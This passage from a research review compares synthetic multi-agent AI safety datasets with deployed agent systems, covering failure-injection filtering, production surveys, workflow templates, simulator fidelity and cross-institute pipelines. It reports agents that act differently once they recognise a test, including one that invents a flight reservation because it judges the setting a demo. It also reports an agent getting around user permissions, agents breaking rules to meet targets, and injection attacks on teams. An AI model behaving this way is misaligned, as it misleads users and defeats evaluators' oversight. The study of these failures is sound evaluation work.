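The formula assumes that the judge is as accurate on the new runs as on the labelled ones. If researchers measure sensitivity on injected failures, which may be easier to spot, they could overestimate it and make the corrected rate too low. Longer traces also give the judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so comparing teams requires measuring the judge's accuracy separately for each one.

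### What filtering removes

Even perfect labels give the wrong failure rate if the researchers have discarded some of the runs because of how they ended. Aegis includes only runs in which the injection worked. Kong and colleagues published the success rate of their injections for five of the six frameworks, which makes it possible to estimate how many attempts they made:

| Framework | Agents disrupted, on average | Attempts that made the team fail | Runs kept | Implied attempts |
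|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Debate | 1.9 of 3 | 76.5% | 2,404 | 3,140 |
| Magentic-One | 1.0 of 5 | 54.5% | 449 | 820 |
| MacNet | 3.6 of 4 | 51.4% | 2,359 | 4,590 |
| AgentVerse | 3.0 of 4 | 43.8% | 1,995 | 4,550 |
| DyLAN | 2.9 of 4 | 34.1% | 1,845 | 5,410 |

The teams withstood the injection in roughly half of these attempts, and the collection leaves out all of those runs, about 9,500 in total. Every framework therefore has a 100% failure rate in the published data, although across all attempts LLM-Debate failed more than twice as often as DyLAN. Kong and colleagues suggest that LLM-Debate's structure makes it more vulnerable and that DyLAN may be better at correcting itself. This is possible, but the injections also differed in severity. Magentic-One failed more than half the time with only one of its five agents disrupted, so it may be more fragile than its place in the table suggests.

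Kong and colleagues also started from a selective set of problems, injecting errors only into those the team had already solved. A team may recover from a mistake more easily on these than on problems at the limit of its ability.

The pipeline in *JANUS* uses an "uncensored" model as its simulated agent, which presumably refuses less often than a standard one. A reviewing model rejects any run that strays from the task, lacks the intended risk or is incomplete. After a rejection, the pipeline tries again, sometimes with the reviewer's comments, until a run passes or the pipeline reaches its retry limit.

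Suppose, for example, that the pipeline tries each scenario up to ten times and accepts a run only if the agent does something unsafe. An agent that behaves unsafely in 5% of runs would produce an accepted run in 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40% of scenarios, and an agent that does so in 20% of runs would produce one in 89%. The second agent behaves unsafely four times as often but would have only about twice as many accepted runs. In the accepted runs alone, both agents would appear to be unsafe every time.

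Training a detector on proportions of dangerous and harmless runs that differ from real use is mostly harmless. The detector needs many examples of both to learn what distinguishes them, and operators can adjust the alarm threshold later. The JANUS training data consists of 75,180 partial traces, of which 45% are safe, 25% unsafe and 30% potentially unsafe. The resulting detector reduced the average attack success rate on four separate benchmarks from 39.7% to 7.1%.

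Filtering can still hurt a detector if it removes a kind of run that the detector will encounter in use. Zhang and colleagues rejected injected runs in which the team recovered, and screened their safe runs for tool errors and off-task steps. Their data therefore contained few cases in which one agent makes a mistake and another catches it, which should be common in any team with a competent reviewer. The detector's false-alarm rate of 2.4% was measured on these unusually clean runs and would probably be higher in deployment.

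Discarding the runs in which the system withstood the injected error is a serious mistake when estimating a failure rate. Suppose the refund team faces 1,000 injected errors, withstands 700, fails on 200 and crashes on the other 100 because of a software fault. Excluding the crashes as invalid, the failure rate is 200 / 900, or 22%, which researchers cannot calculate from the 200 failures alone. They should therefore publish the number of attempts and the reason for each rejection.

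Removing the 100 crashed runs is reasonable only if crashes are unrelated to safety. If long runs crash more often and also have more safety failures, removing the crashes makes the team look safer than it is. AgentDoG's pipeline discards about 48% of its traces, some because the tool calls are malformed and others because the events don't match the planned label. These discards don't bias a failure rate in AgentDoG, because the plan determines how each trace ends. If researchers applied the same checks to agents that chose their own actions, they would also discard the runs in which an agent avoided the planned failure.

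## What deployed agent applications look like

Nobody has published a census of deployed agent applications. The evidence comes from a survey of practitioners, public workflow templates, code repositories and companies' accounts of their own systems. All four are weakest on the two properties that matter most for synthetic teams, the number of agents and the topology. Incident reports and live attack exercises show how systems fail, not what typical ones look like.

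### The production survey

In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) present the most detailed evidence on deployed agents, which they collected between April and November 2025. They surveyed 306 practitioners and analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or in a pilot. They also interviewed the teams behind 20 systems, 14 in production and six in pilots. Every survey question was optional, so many results are based on far fewer than 86 answers.

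Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams used structured workflows, in which developers set the sequence of tasks in advance and the agent decides how to carry out each one. For example, a system that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. One team let its agent explore freely, but only in a sandbox.

In the survey, 68% of deployed agents ran fewer than ten steps before a person had to intervene, and 47% ran fewer than five. Sixty people answered this question, so the 68% would have a margin of error of about 12 points even if the respondents were a random sample. Runs were longer when Pan and colleagues included prototypes and research systems. Long synthetic tasks such as OpenART's, with a median of 97 tool calls, may therefore resemble the prototypes of 2025 more than that year's deployed systems.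 However, a step in the survey is not necessarily one tool call.

Deployed agents had wide access to information but limited power to change anything. About 90% of the systems took information from databases, and 69% retrieved confidential data. Six of the interviewed teams made their agents read-only. One of these agents investigates outages and drafts a plan, which an engineer then carries out. Three teams kept agents in sandboxes, and one put a layer of restricted tools between the agent and the live systems. Another gave the agent the same permissions as its user, but found that it could sometimes get around them.

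The most common domains were technology (48%), finance and banking (44%) and corporate services (42%), and a system could belong to more than one. Just over half of the systems served a company's own employees, 40% served external customers, and fewer than 8% served other software. People checked the outputs in 74% of the systems whose developers answered a question about evaluation. A refund system from 2025 would therefore probably have had a person review and release the payment, unlike the refund team.

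About half of the prompts were under 500 tokens (a few hundred words), but one in eight was over 10,000. The long prompts had often grown because developers kept adding rules and exceptions as problems came up, a history that a newly generated refund agent lacks.

The survey gives less information about team size because Pan and colleagues report the number of models in each system, which can differ from the number of agents. Of 22 systems, 13 combined two or more models, but three agents can share one model, and a single agent can use a cheap model for simple work and a stronger one for hard work.

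The respondents were also volunteers, and developers with weak oversight may have been less willing to take part. Pan and colleagues found them through a summit, a meetup, an online course and professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. Respondents who had worked on several systems described only the most familiar or most developed one, so abandoned systems are probably underrepresented. Pan and colleagues present the results as qualitative evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

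### Public workflow templates

Templates let researchers inspect a design directly instead of asking its developer. The largest studies use n8n, a platform where people automate work by connecting steps, called nodes. A node might wait for an email, query a database or call a language model. Users can publish their finished workflows as templates for others to copy.

Tang, Zhou and Chen (2026), in *Characterizing Large Language Model Agentic Workflows*, analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows that include a language model. They classified 23% as a single straight chain, 22% as branching and merging, 19% as containing a loop, and 19% as having several separate parts.

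These graphs connect steps, so they do not show how the agents in a team are connected. An n8n version of the refund team would have nodes for the incoming message, the order lookup and the payment, as well as the three agents. A workflow with many branches may contain only one model, which sorts emails into folders. Most of the AI components were simple. Of the 8,849 AI configurations that Tang and colleagues counted, 37% were a model with nothing attached, and 8% combined a model with memory and tools. The most common main tasks were generating text (31% of workflows) and extracting information (18%), while 17% involved planning or carrying out a task in several steps.

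In 68% of the workflows, the model's output could lead to an external action, such as sending a message or updating a database. In 27%, Tang and colleagues found no check between the output and the action. They found a step requiring human approval in 167 workflows, or 2.8%. They found error handling in 30% of the workflows but could trace it to a model's output in only 11%.

The 2.8% is much lower than the 74% of surveyed systems in which people checked the outputs, but the two figures measure different things. Tang and colleagues counted explicit approval steps. One of their examples sorts incoming email and saves replies as drafts, which a person still has to send, but the workflow has no approval step. The stakes may also be lower for someone automating personal messages than for a company processing insurance claims. On the other hand, the researchers counted a workflow as human-controlled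 if even one of its routes to an external action required approval, so some of the 167 may also have routes that don't require it.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Review to Reuse*, sorted 10,803 n8n templates by purpose:

| Purpose | Share of templates |
|---|---|
| Customer operations | 28% |
| Data analytics | 22% |
| Personal assistance | 22% |
| Content production | 19% |
| Other | 9% |

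The median template had 17 nodes, and its longest path had eight steps. Half of the templates sent requests to outside web services, and a third used Google Sheets. Wu and colleagues found a strict sequence in 17% and at least one loop in 24%, which roughly matches the other study, but this is weak confirmation because both studies drew on the same public library. Only 51% of the templates had an AI step, so the purposes describe automation in general rather than agent use.

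Some public templates may never have run. Many are tutorials or demonstrations, and companies keep most of their own workflows private. Both studies also count a template that thousands of people use the same as one that nobody has copied. The files do not record what happens when a workflow runs, so Tang and colleagues treat their results as evidence of how people design workflows.

### Open-source projects and their faults

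Code repositories show which frameworks developers use to build agents. For *An Empirical Study of Agent Developer Practices in AI Agent Frameworks*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) collected 1,575 agent projects from the code-sharing site GitHub, covering the period to July 2025. They found that a framework's number of stars, GitHub's equivalent of "likes", was a poor guide to its use. MetaGPT, which organises agents like a software company, had 59,200 stars but appeared in two of the projects, while LangGraph had 20,600 stars and appeared in 26.

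Researchers who choose frameworks by GitHub stars could build a collection of synthetic workflows on software that few developers use. Even widely used frameworks may be unrepresentative of deployed systems, because 17 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed had written their own agent software. A failure caused by the way a public framework passes messages might not occur in those teams' systems.

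Wang and colleagues also report that 96% of the projects in the top quarter by stars combined two or more frameworks, which is hard to reconcile with their other figures. A quarter of the 1,575 projects is about 394, so the top quarter alone should account for at least 756 uses of a framework, but the whole dataset records only 199 uses of the ten leading frameworks. The project labels may miss many uses, or developers may be combining frameworks outside the top ten.

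*Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) examines 944 issue reports about multi-agent features, selected from 22,848 resolved or closed reports in 21 popular projects. The largest group (22.0%) concerned coordinating and running agents, including failed handovers and teams that never stopped. Another 14.7% concerned memory and shared state. In one report, the second agent often could not see what the first had stored, a problem similar to the refund agent's missing delivery date.

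Security accounted for 0.3%, or about three reports. This figure may understate how common security failures are in deployed systems, because people often report vulnerabilities privately and victims may not notice an attack.

The other percentages are also rough. Rehman and colleagues judged 102 of a random sample of 500 reports to be about multi-agent features, which would imply about 4,700 in the full set, but their final selection contains 944. They may have applied a stricter standard for that selection or missed many relevant reports. In addition, most of the 21 projects are tools for building agents. Their users report problems they meet during development, many of which a company would fix before launch.

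A repository does not necessarily contain a deployed application. It may hold a weekend experiment or the code behind a busy service, and its number of stars does not show which.

### Longer runs in 2026

Agents have become more autonomous since the production survey ended. Some of the best measurements concern Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reproduces figures showing that Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted more than 42 minutes, where a turn is the agent's work in response to one user message. These figures predate the models of late 2026, so long turns are probably more common now.

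Users also give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. According to a summary by CFA UK, a professional body for investors, new users let Claude Code act without step-by-step approval in about 20% of sessions, and experienced users do so in over 40%. Experienced users interrupt it more often, too. On the most complex tasks, the agent stops to ask for clarification more than twice as often as people interrupt it. Synthetic workflows often have nobody to answer such questions, so an agent that would normally ask has to guess or give up.

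Latent Space, an AI newsletter, reports from the same research that about 73% of tool calls appeared to have a person in the loop and 0.8% appeared irreversible. If each call independently had a 0.8% chance of being irreversible, a run of 97 calls would have a 1 − 0.992⁹⁷ ≈ 54% chance of containing at least one irreversible call. In practice, irreversible calls probably cluster in certain kinds of work, so a smaller share of runs would contain one.

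These figures come from one company's customers, and about half of the tool calls were for software engineering, where automatic tests can catch many mistakes. By Anthropic's count, the share of GitHub projects with active coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. This evidence doesn't show whether a bank's customer-service agents now run for longer without a person.

### Large teams: experiments and products

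The largest documented teams are mostly experiments. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a run in which 1,000 of Anthropic's agents reproduced a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 28.7 hours. One agent led the other 999. Each worked in a sandbox without internet access, and a classifier checked every command and file edit before it ran. The researchers call this a "toy experiment", and the agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove and 47 results from an earlier proof. That proof came from a September research project, also not a product, in which dozens of Anthropic's agents worked for 11 days under a researcher's direction.

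The assigned roles in the 1,000-agent team form a star, with the lead at the centre. However, the agents also used a shared database to claim tasks and leave notes, so two helpers could exchange information without going through the lead. A topology drawn from the role descriptions alone would omit most of the routes that information could take.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) covers several smaller experiments. In one, 45 agents with a shared forum searched 15 open-source projects for security flaws. In another, teams of 10 to 80 agents spent 12 hours building a fantasy game. For its practical security work, Anthropic also uses a simpler arrangement where many agents search separate pieces of code without communicating. These are many single-agent runs rather than a multi-agent workflow, so a reported number of "agents deployed" may not show whether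 the agents worked together.

Anthropic describes true multi-agent systems as "still in their infancy". Its agents work together efficiently when one can treat another like a tool, with a clear request and a clear reply, but have more trouble as long-lived equals with separate goals. This is consistent with the structured workflows in the production survey. But agents with conflicting goals seem to meet in real deployments too. Anthropic ran an experiment in which three agents had incompatible instructions for the same program, and based it on behaviour it had seen in deployment.

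Products with teams of agents are now available. *Claude Code Swarms* (Osmani, 2026) describes a Claude Code feature in which a lead agent delegates work to several others that run in parallel. Users have to switch it on, and we can't infer from its existence how many do or how large their teams are.

Other products put agents into groups of people. Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* describes earlier use as "single-player", meaning one person working with one agent, and contrasts this with Claude Tag, which works in a shared workspace. Willison (2026), in *A Fireside Chat with Cat and Thariq from the Claude Code team*, reports that Claude Tag lands 65% of that team's product-engineering pull requests (proposed code changes). This shows heavy use of a real product, although the users work for the company that makes it.

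Agents that belong to different people can now also interact. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai et al., 2026) lists several products that allow this. With DoorDash's command-line tool, several people's agents can add food to one group order. Slack Code brings agents from different companies into a team's channels, and OpenAI's dots give each person an agent in a space shared with colleagues. No single developer writes the full specification of such a group, because each person brings an agent with its own instructions. Paliskara and colleagues tested agents in similar situations, but they used four invented environments with simulated users rather than the products themselves.

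### Deployed applications beside synthetic collections

Statistical tests of similarity need measured distributions, which are available for few of the properties below. "Usual choice" means common practice in the collections covered so far, though individual collections differ.

| Property | Deployed applications | Usual choice in synthetic collections |
|---|---|---|
| Number of agents | Unknown; the largest documented teams are experiments | One for many safety benchmarks; two to ten for most teams |
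| Topology | Unknown for messages between agents; 16 of the 20 teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed fixed the sequence of tasks | Star, chain or mesh, fixed before the run |
| Control of the agents | Shares unknown; some 2026 products let different users' agents meet | One research team specifies every agent |
| Steps before a person intervenes | Fewer than ten in 68% of surveyed systems in 2025; current figure unknown | Nobody intervenes; runs last from a few steps to about 100 tool calls |
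| Tools | Databases in about 90% of surveyed systems; web services and spreadsheets are common in n8n templates | Imitated tools or small programmed sandboxes, less often real software |
| Permissions | Often read-only or restricted in the interviewed teams' systems; 68% of the workflows that Tang and colleagues studied can lead to an external action | Enough access to cause the harm under study |
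| Data | Confidential in 69% of surveyed systems | Fictional or public |
| Domains | Technology, finance and corporate services in the survey; customer operations is the largest group of n8n templates | Coding, web browsing, mathematics, research questions and customer service |
| Human oversight | People check outputs in 74% of surveyed systems; 2.8% of n8n workflows with a language model have an explicit approval step | Usually none during the run |
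| Models | Several in 13 of 22 surveyed systems; how agents share them is unknown | Often the same model for every agent |
| Agent software | Written in-house by 17 of the 20 interviewed teams | Public frameworks or the researchers' own software |
| Changes in membership during a run | Unknown | Rare; 42 of 44 evaluations fix the members in advance |

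## Testing how realistic a synthetic collection is

A collection can be realistic in one respect and unrealistic in another. The refund team could run on a real order system, for example, and still serve invented customers who behave like no real ones. Four kinds of realism are worth separating, because each needs its own test:

| Kind of realism | Question for the refund team | Suitable test |
|---|---|---|
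| Structure | Do real refund systems have this many agents, with these connections, tools and permissions? | Compare how common each property is in the collection and among deployed systems |
| Environment | Would a real order database and payment system respond in the same way? | Send the same actions to both and compare the results |
| Behaviour | Do the agents act as they would with real customers? | See whether a classifier can tell synthetic traces from deployed ones |
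| Failures | Do the agents make the mistakes that real teams make, and about as often? | Compare the kinds and rates of failure with labelled records, and check whether a detector trained on one set works on the other |

All of these tests need data from deployed systems. Researchers who lack such data have to rely on weaker arguments.

### Resemblance to named products

The weakest argument that a synthetic collection is realistic is that it resembles existing products. Hagag and colleagues write that ORBIT's teams, in which a coordinator directs specialists with a few tools each, closely match Magentic-One, Salesforce's Agentforce and Anthropic's multi-agent systems. They also liken their multi-issue coding scenario to running several coding agents on one repository. They don't measure any of these similarities.

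The comparison shows that teams of specialists arranged in a star exist outside ORBIT. But a researcher who is free to choose both the product and the feature to compare can find a match for almost any design. Magentic-One is a star, like many of ORBIT's browser teams, but it gives all web browsing to one agent, while ORBIT can divide browsing among several specialists. Whether it matches those teams therefore depends on whether one compares topology or division of labour. It is closer to ORBIT's desktop teams, which can have separate agents for email, the browser, documents and code.

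Finding a deployed product that matches a synthetic workflow also doesn't show how common that design is. A better test would be to choose the properties in advance, record them for a sample of deployed systems, and compare how often each occurs in the sample and in the collection. If star topologies made up 90% of the collection and 60% of the sample, readers would at least know the size of the gap. Nobody has published such a sample for topology.

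### Aegis's similarity test

Kong and colleagues measured how similar test traces from Aegis, whose failures they had injected, were to traces from MAST and Who&When, which they call real-world benchmarks. They first removed timestamps, file paths and other formatting that would reveal a trace's origin. They then used a small language model to turn each trace into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. When they plotted the embeddings in two dimensions, the three collections were thoroughly mixed.

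They also calculated a silhouette score, which measures how far apart two labelled groups are. For each trace, let *a* be its average distance from the other traces with the same label ("real" or "synthetic"), and let *b* be its average distance from the traces with the other label. The trace's score is

**s = (b − a) / max(a, b)**

and the overall score is the average across all traces. A score near 1 means two compact, well-separated groups. A score of 0 means that traces are typically as close to the other group as to their own, and a negative score means that they are closer to the other group. The score for Aegis was 0.11, which is what a trace would get if it were 0.80 from its own group and 0.90 from the other.

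Comparing the centres of the collections gave a similar result. The centre of Aegis was 0.521 from the centre of one reference collection and 0.398 from that of the other, while the two reference centres were 0.490 apart. Kong and colleagues conclude that Aegis falls within the normal range of variation between real datasets.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, partly because a silhouette score can be close to zero for groups that are easy to tell apart. Suppose two groups of traces vary independently in 384 directions, one for each dimension of this model's embeddings, with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Their centres are 4 units apart in one direction and the same in all the others. The typical distance between two traces is then √(2 × 384) ≈ 27.7 within a group and √(2 × 384 + 4²) = 28.0 between groups, which gives a silhouette score of about 0.01. But a program that used only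 the direction in which the centres differ would sort about 98% of the traces correctly. Real embeddings have fewer independent directions, so the contrast between the score and the accuracy would usually be less extreme.

The embedding may also miss small changes that matter. Changing the coffee grinder's delivery from 45 days ago to 25 would make the refund legitimate but hardly change the embedding. The model that Kong and colleagues used also reads only the first 256 word pieces of a text by default, or roughly 200 words. If they kept that setting, the comparison covered little more than the opening of each trace, and many of the injected errors would come later.

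The failures in MAST and Who&When are real in the sense that they occurred naturally, but they come largely from research frameworks working on benchmark tasks. Who&When and Aegis also share a source of questions, GAIA, and a framework, Magentic-One, so some overlap between them is expected whether or not either resembles a company's refund system.

Aegis looked less realistic in a test of its usefulness than it did in the embeddings. As described earlier, training a model on Aegis barely improved the model's ability to identify the faulty agents in Who&When, which suggests that the failures in the two collections differ in ways the embeddings did not capture.

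### A stricter test with a classifier

A classifier two-sample test looks for any difference that helps to separate the collections, instead of comparing average distances. It works like this:

1. Collect equal numbers of synthetic and deployed traces, matched by task so that the classifier can't succeed just by telling refunds from mathematics problems.
2. Train a classifier on half of them to label each trace "synthetic" or "deployed".
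3. Measure its accuracy on the other half, having kept all traces from the same template in the same half.

If the two kinds of trace do not differ, the expected accuracy is 50%. With 400 independent test traces, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 400) = 2.5 percentage points, so an accuracy above about 55% would be evidence of a difference.

The classifier's accuracy also indicates how large the difference is. If it labels 80% of the synthetic traces and 20% of the deployed ones "synthetic", it has found a pattern that is 60 percentage points more common in the synthetic traces. In general, the gap is 2 × accuracy − 1. If the best possible classifier reached only 52%, the share of traces with any given visible property, such as ending in failure, could differ by at most 4 points. Researchers can't know that they have found the best possible classifier, though, so a result near 50% is reassuring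 but doesn't prove that the two collections are alike.

A classifier may separate synthetic from deployed traces accurately for a trivial reason, such as invented customers who all have "example.com" email addresses. Researchers should find out which features the classifier relies on, remove the trivial ones and retrain it. They also need a baseline, because deployed systems differ from one another. If a classifier can tell two companies' refund agents apart 90% of the time, then telling synthetic traces from deployed ones with 90% accuracy is not evidence that the synthetic traces are unusually different.

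Companies keep their traces private, which is again the obstacle. But a company could run this test on its own records and publish only the accuracy and the most informative features, which would reveal much less about its customers than the traces would.

### Simulated customers

Even a visible difference between synthetic and deployed traces may not change an experiment's result. Researchers can check this by running the same task with and without the simulation, or with two versions of the simulation.

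*Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) describes a study of this kind by Seshadri and colleagues, who used customer-service tasks for an online shop. Language models played the customers in some conversations, and people from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria played them in others. Changing the model that played the customer changed the agents' success rate by up to 9 percentage points. This comparison is fairly well controlled, but it is between simulated customers, so the 9 points don't measure the gap between simulated and real customers.

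Compared with real people, simulated customers made agents look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones. The average score on a benchmark that mixed the two could therefore be about right even though the scores for both kinds of task were wrong. The simulated customers also asked more questions and were more polite. Agents succeeded less often with speakers of African American Vernacular English than with speakers of Standard American English, and the simulations were also less accurate for them.

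Politeness could matter a good deal for the refund team. A patient simulated customer who answers every question gives the triage agent several chances to ask when the grinder arrived, which it would not get from a real customer who writes one angry sentence and leaves.

### Higher fidelity and higher unsafe rates

Li and colleagues reviewed 40 safety benchmarks and concluded that more realistic environments produce higher rates of unsafe behavior. Their main example compares OpenAgentSafety, which runs real tools in containers, with ToolEmu, in which a language model imitates the tools. In OpenAgentSafety, agents behaved unsafely in 50% to 86% of the tasks that gave them an opportunity to, even when the request was harmless. The rate for ToolEmu is 23.9%.

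This comparison is heavily confounded because the two benchmarks have different tasks, agents and scoring rules, and because 23.9% is the failure rate of the safest agent in ToolEmu, not the average. Fidelity may account for some of the difference, but it's impossible to tell how much from these numbers.

The same review also shows how large the other influences can be. Li and colleagues compared twelve models on four benchmarks and found no consistent ranking. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings agree and close to 0 when they are unrelated, was 0.10. Two of the benchmarks, AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench, run in containers, so they have the same level of fidelity. On AgentDojo, 100% of attacks against Claude Opus 4.6 succeeded. On ODCV-Bench, which tests whether agents break rules to meet a target, the same model misbehaved in 12% of runs. Because two benchmarks at one level can differ by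 88 points for one model, a smaller gap between two benchmarks at different levels is weak evidence about fidelity.

Li and colleagues offer a plausible mechanism in which an agent may look safe because it is not capable enough to finish a harmful action. To test whether fidelity itself matters, researchers would have to run the same agents on the same tasks with both imitated and real tools, and score the results by the same rule.

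### SimVerity: checking a simulator against a camera

In *SimVerity*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison for smart homes. They executed the same plans in a simulator and in a real home, where a camera monitored the lights. They counted a session only after confirming that the camera could distinguish "on" from "off". In each trial, they sent a command to a light and checked the result after a set delay, which could be as short as 0.05 seconds.

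The simulator passed all 240 light trials. In the real home, the result depended on what the researchers counted as success:

| Check in the real home | Failures in 240 trials |
|---|---|
| The command had finished by the time of the check | 240 |
| The software reported the correct state | 20 |
| The camera saw the correct state | 42 |
| The light reached the correct state in the end | 0 |

Of the 240 trials that passed in the simulator, 42 (17.5%) failed on camera. These failures were brief, mostly a light that was still on a fraction of a second after the command to switch it off. Every trial has a simulated twin with the same plan and the same check, so different tasks or scoring rules can't explain the gap. This comparison is the best-controlled evidence here that a simulator can miss failures.

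However, that number comes from one home and a particular set of delays. Zhan and colleagues repeated the audit at two other sites with different devices and found no failures in the reported or final state, because the software there waited for a device to confirm a change before reporting it. The cameras at those sites could not time events shorter than a second, so the audit could not check for brief failures. The 240 trials also followed fixed plans. In a smaller test with a live agent that chose its own actions, the camera recorded 12 failures in 32 trials.

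Live agents make such pairs harder to build because an agent may act differently in the simulator than in the home. In one set of simulated trials, two agent programs that the researchers wrote followed the intended scenario in only 52% to 88% of runs. One of them followed it in every run after a switch to a stronger model and a different provider.

A light that goes off a quarter of a second late is harmless, but a delay could matter in the refund workflow, where a sandbox would probably update the balance at once and a real bank might show a payment as pending for days. If the shop gave the refund agent a tool for checking whether a payment has gone through, the check would always succeed in the sandbox. With the real bank, the agent might find no completed payment and request a second one, and more sandbox runs would not reveal this failure.

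Adding a second simulator did not help. Its results matched the first simulator's wherever both produced a result, and both missed the same failures. Real measurements were useful. Zhan and colleagues used earlier trials to estimate how likely each kind of check was to fail, then used those estimates to predict failures in a new situation, where a door sensor triggered a lamp. Their predictions beat a simpler baseline in all eleven sessions. However, a plain lookup table of each device's past delays beat their predictions in seven of the eight sessions with controlled lighting.

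### The same scenarios on two pipelines

A result might also depend on the software a laboratory wrote. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues tested this by having the Singapore and Korea AI Safety Institutes run the same 12 scenarios on separately built pipelines. Each institute designed six scenarios involving ordinary office or customer-service work with no attacker. In one scenario, a customer whose file contained a confidential risk warning requested a refund. Each institute ran three models ten times per scenario, and all the tests used single agents.

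The percentages below are the shares of runs that met every safety criterion and every correctness criterion:

| Scenarios | Model | Fully safe: Singapore's pipeline | Fully safe: Korea's pipeline | Fully correct: Singapore's pipeline | Fully correct: Korea's pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's six | A | 52% | 57% | 38% | 42% |
| Singapore's six | B | 100% | 98% | 58% | 35% |
| Singapore's six | C | 55% | 47% | 50% | 43% |
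| Korea's six | A | 46% | 40% | 71% | 70% |
| Korea's six | B | 60% | 53% | 75% | 67% |
| Korea's six | C | 37% | 38% | 65% | 50% |

The safety results were fairly similar on the two pipelines, differing by less than 8 points in every row. Model B was the safest on both, but the order of Models A and C on Singapore's scenarios changed. Correctness varied more, by as much as 23 points for Model B.

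However, with about 60 runs on each side, the study could easily miss a moderate difference. For rates near 50%, the standard error of the gap between pipelines would be about 9 percentage points even if all runs were independent, and these runs come from only six scenarios per set.

Results on individual scenarios also varied much more than the averages. On the refund task, Model A was fully correct and fully safe in 40% of runs on Singapore's pipeline, but met every safety criterion in at most 20% on Korea's. On a task about welcoming new employees, Model C was fully correct and safe in 80% of runs on Korea's pipeline and at most 40% on Singapore's. Each figure comes from ten runs, so chance could explain much of the gaps. Still, someone who built only one of these scenarios could have reached quite different conclusions depending on which pipeline they used.

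The study can't identify which part of a pipeline was responsible, because several parts differed. Singapore imitated some tools, while Korea connected its agents to some live services, including a Slack workspace. Singapore's simulated user took part in the conversation directly, but Korea's agents had to call a tool to ask the user anything. The limits on run length also differed. Singapore excluded 17 of its 180 runs of Korea's scenarios for exceeding the limit, while Korea excluded none.

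Even the similar safety scores are based on somewhat different evidence. If an agent never sent an email, for example, the judge had no email to check for leaks and marked that criterion as not applicable. The judge marked 0% to 3% of safety criteria as not applicable on Singapore's pipeline and 5% to 19% on Korea's.

Both institutes also used the same scenarios, the same criteria and the same model as judge and simulated user. An unrealistic feature of any of these would affect both sets of results, much as Zhan and colleagues' two simulators missed the same failures. In about 5% of Singapore's runs, the simulated user started to act as the assistant, although the conversation usually recovered. In one flight-booking run, after the agent said it couldn't find the reservation, the simulated customer made up a confirmation number and flight times, which the agent then relied on.

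### Agents that recognise a test

An agent may behave differently if it notices that its surroundings are artificial. Baek and colleagues tried to keep agents from noticing by hiding local web addresses and file paths and by giving records plausible dates. They looked for runs in which an agent explicitly said that it was in a test. Such runs were rare and occurred only in the flight booking scenario, one of 12.

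When agents did recognize a test, it sometimes changed what they did. After the booking site rejected a card, one agent decided that the site was a demonstration and looked for a test payment button. Another could not open an external booking page, so it invented a reservation and started adding the flights to the user's calendar. It justified this by calling its surroundings a "demo/test environment". These cases give a lower limit on how often agents recognize a test, since an agent can notice one without mentioning it.

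Recognition can push a measured failure rate in either direction. Let *r* be the share of runs in which the agent recognises the test, *u* its unsafe rate when it does not, and *v* its unsafe rate when it does. Then

**Measured rate = (1 − r) × u + r × v**

and the error is r × (v − u). Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent is unsafe in 10% of the runs it takes to be real and recognises 30% of its runs as tests. If it is on its best behaviour in those, and unsafe in only 2%, the measured rate is 0.7 × 10% + 0.3 × 2% = 7.6%, which is too low. If it decides instead that nothing it does has consequences, and is unsafe in 30%, the measured rate is 16%, which is too high. The flight-booking agents were closer to the second pattern. A refund agent that took the payment tool for a stub might likewise approve a payment that it would otherwise have questioned.

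Researchers could estimate this effect by changing only the clue that the scenario is a test. For example, they could run the refund scenario with an obviously fake shop and with a convincing one, assign runs to the two versions at random, and compare the unsafe rates. Equal rates could mean that recognition has no effect, or that the agents recognized both versions as tests. Comparing runs in which an agent mentions a test with runs in which it does not would be a poor way to estimate the effect, because the runs may also differ in other ways. In both flight-booking examples, something had already gone wrong before the agent mentioned a test, and a rejected card makes failure more likely whatever the agent believes.

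Using production records is another way to remove artificial clues, because the opening of a real conversation is authentic. Zhan and colleagues cite *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams and colleagues, 2026), which uses earlier traffic to forecast how common a behaviour will be.

A replayed record contains replies only to what the original agent did. If the old refund agent asked for an order number and the new one asks for a photograph of the broken grinder, the record contains no reply to that request, and a simulated customer has to take over. From then on, the replay has the same problems as any other simulation. A shop that tests its agents this way should therefore note the step at which each replay departs from the original, and report failures before and after that step separately.

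## What experiments on synthetic systems have found

Synthetic systems are better suited to comparing designs than to measuring how often any one design fails. The most detailed comparison comes from Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026), in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security*. They took three existing tests of whether a single agent will carry out harmful requests and gave the same requests to teams:

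- BrowserART has 100 harmful tasks on mock websites, such as phishing and fraud.
- RedCode-Gen has 160 requests for malicious code.
- OS-Harm supplied 44 tasks on a virtual desktop, including harassment and forgery.

The only attacker is the user who makes the request. None of the prompts contain safety instructions, so any refusal comes from the model's own training. The researchers compared 13 configurations: a single agent, six stars that divide the work differently, a chain, a mesh, and four versions of the star and mesh in which agents see more of the run's history. They tested six models on the browser tasks, three on the desktop tasks and two on the code tasks.

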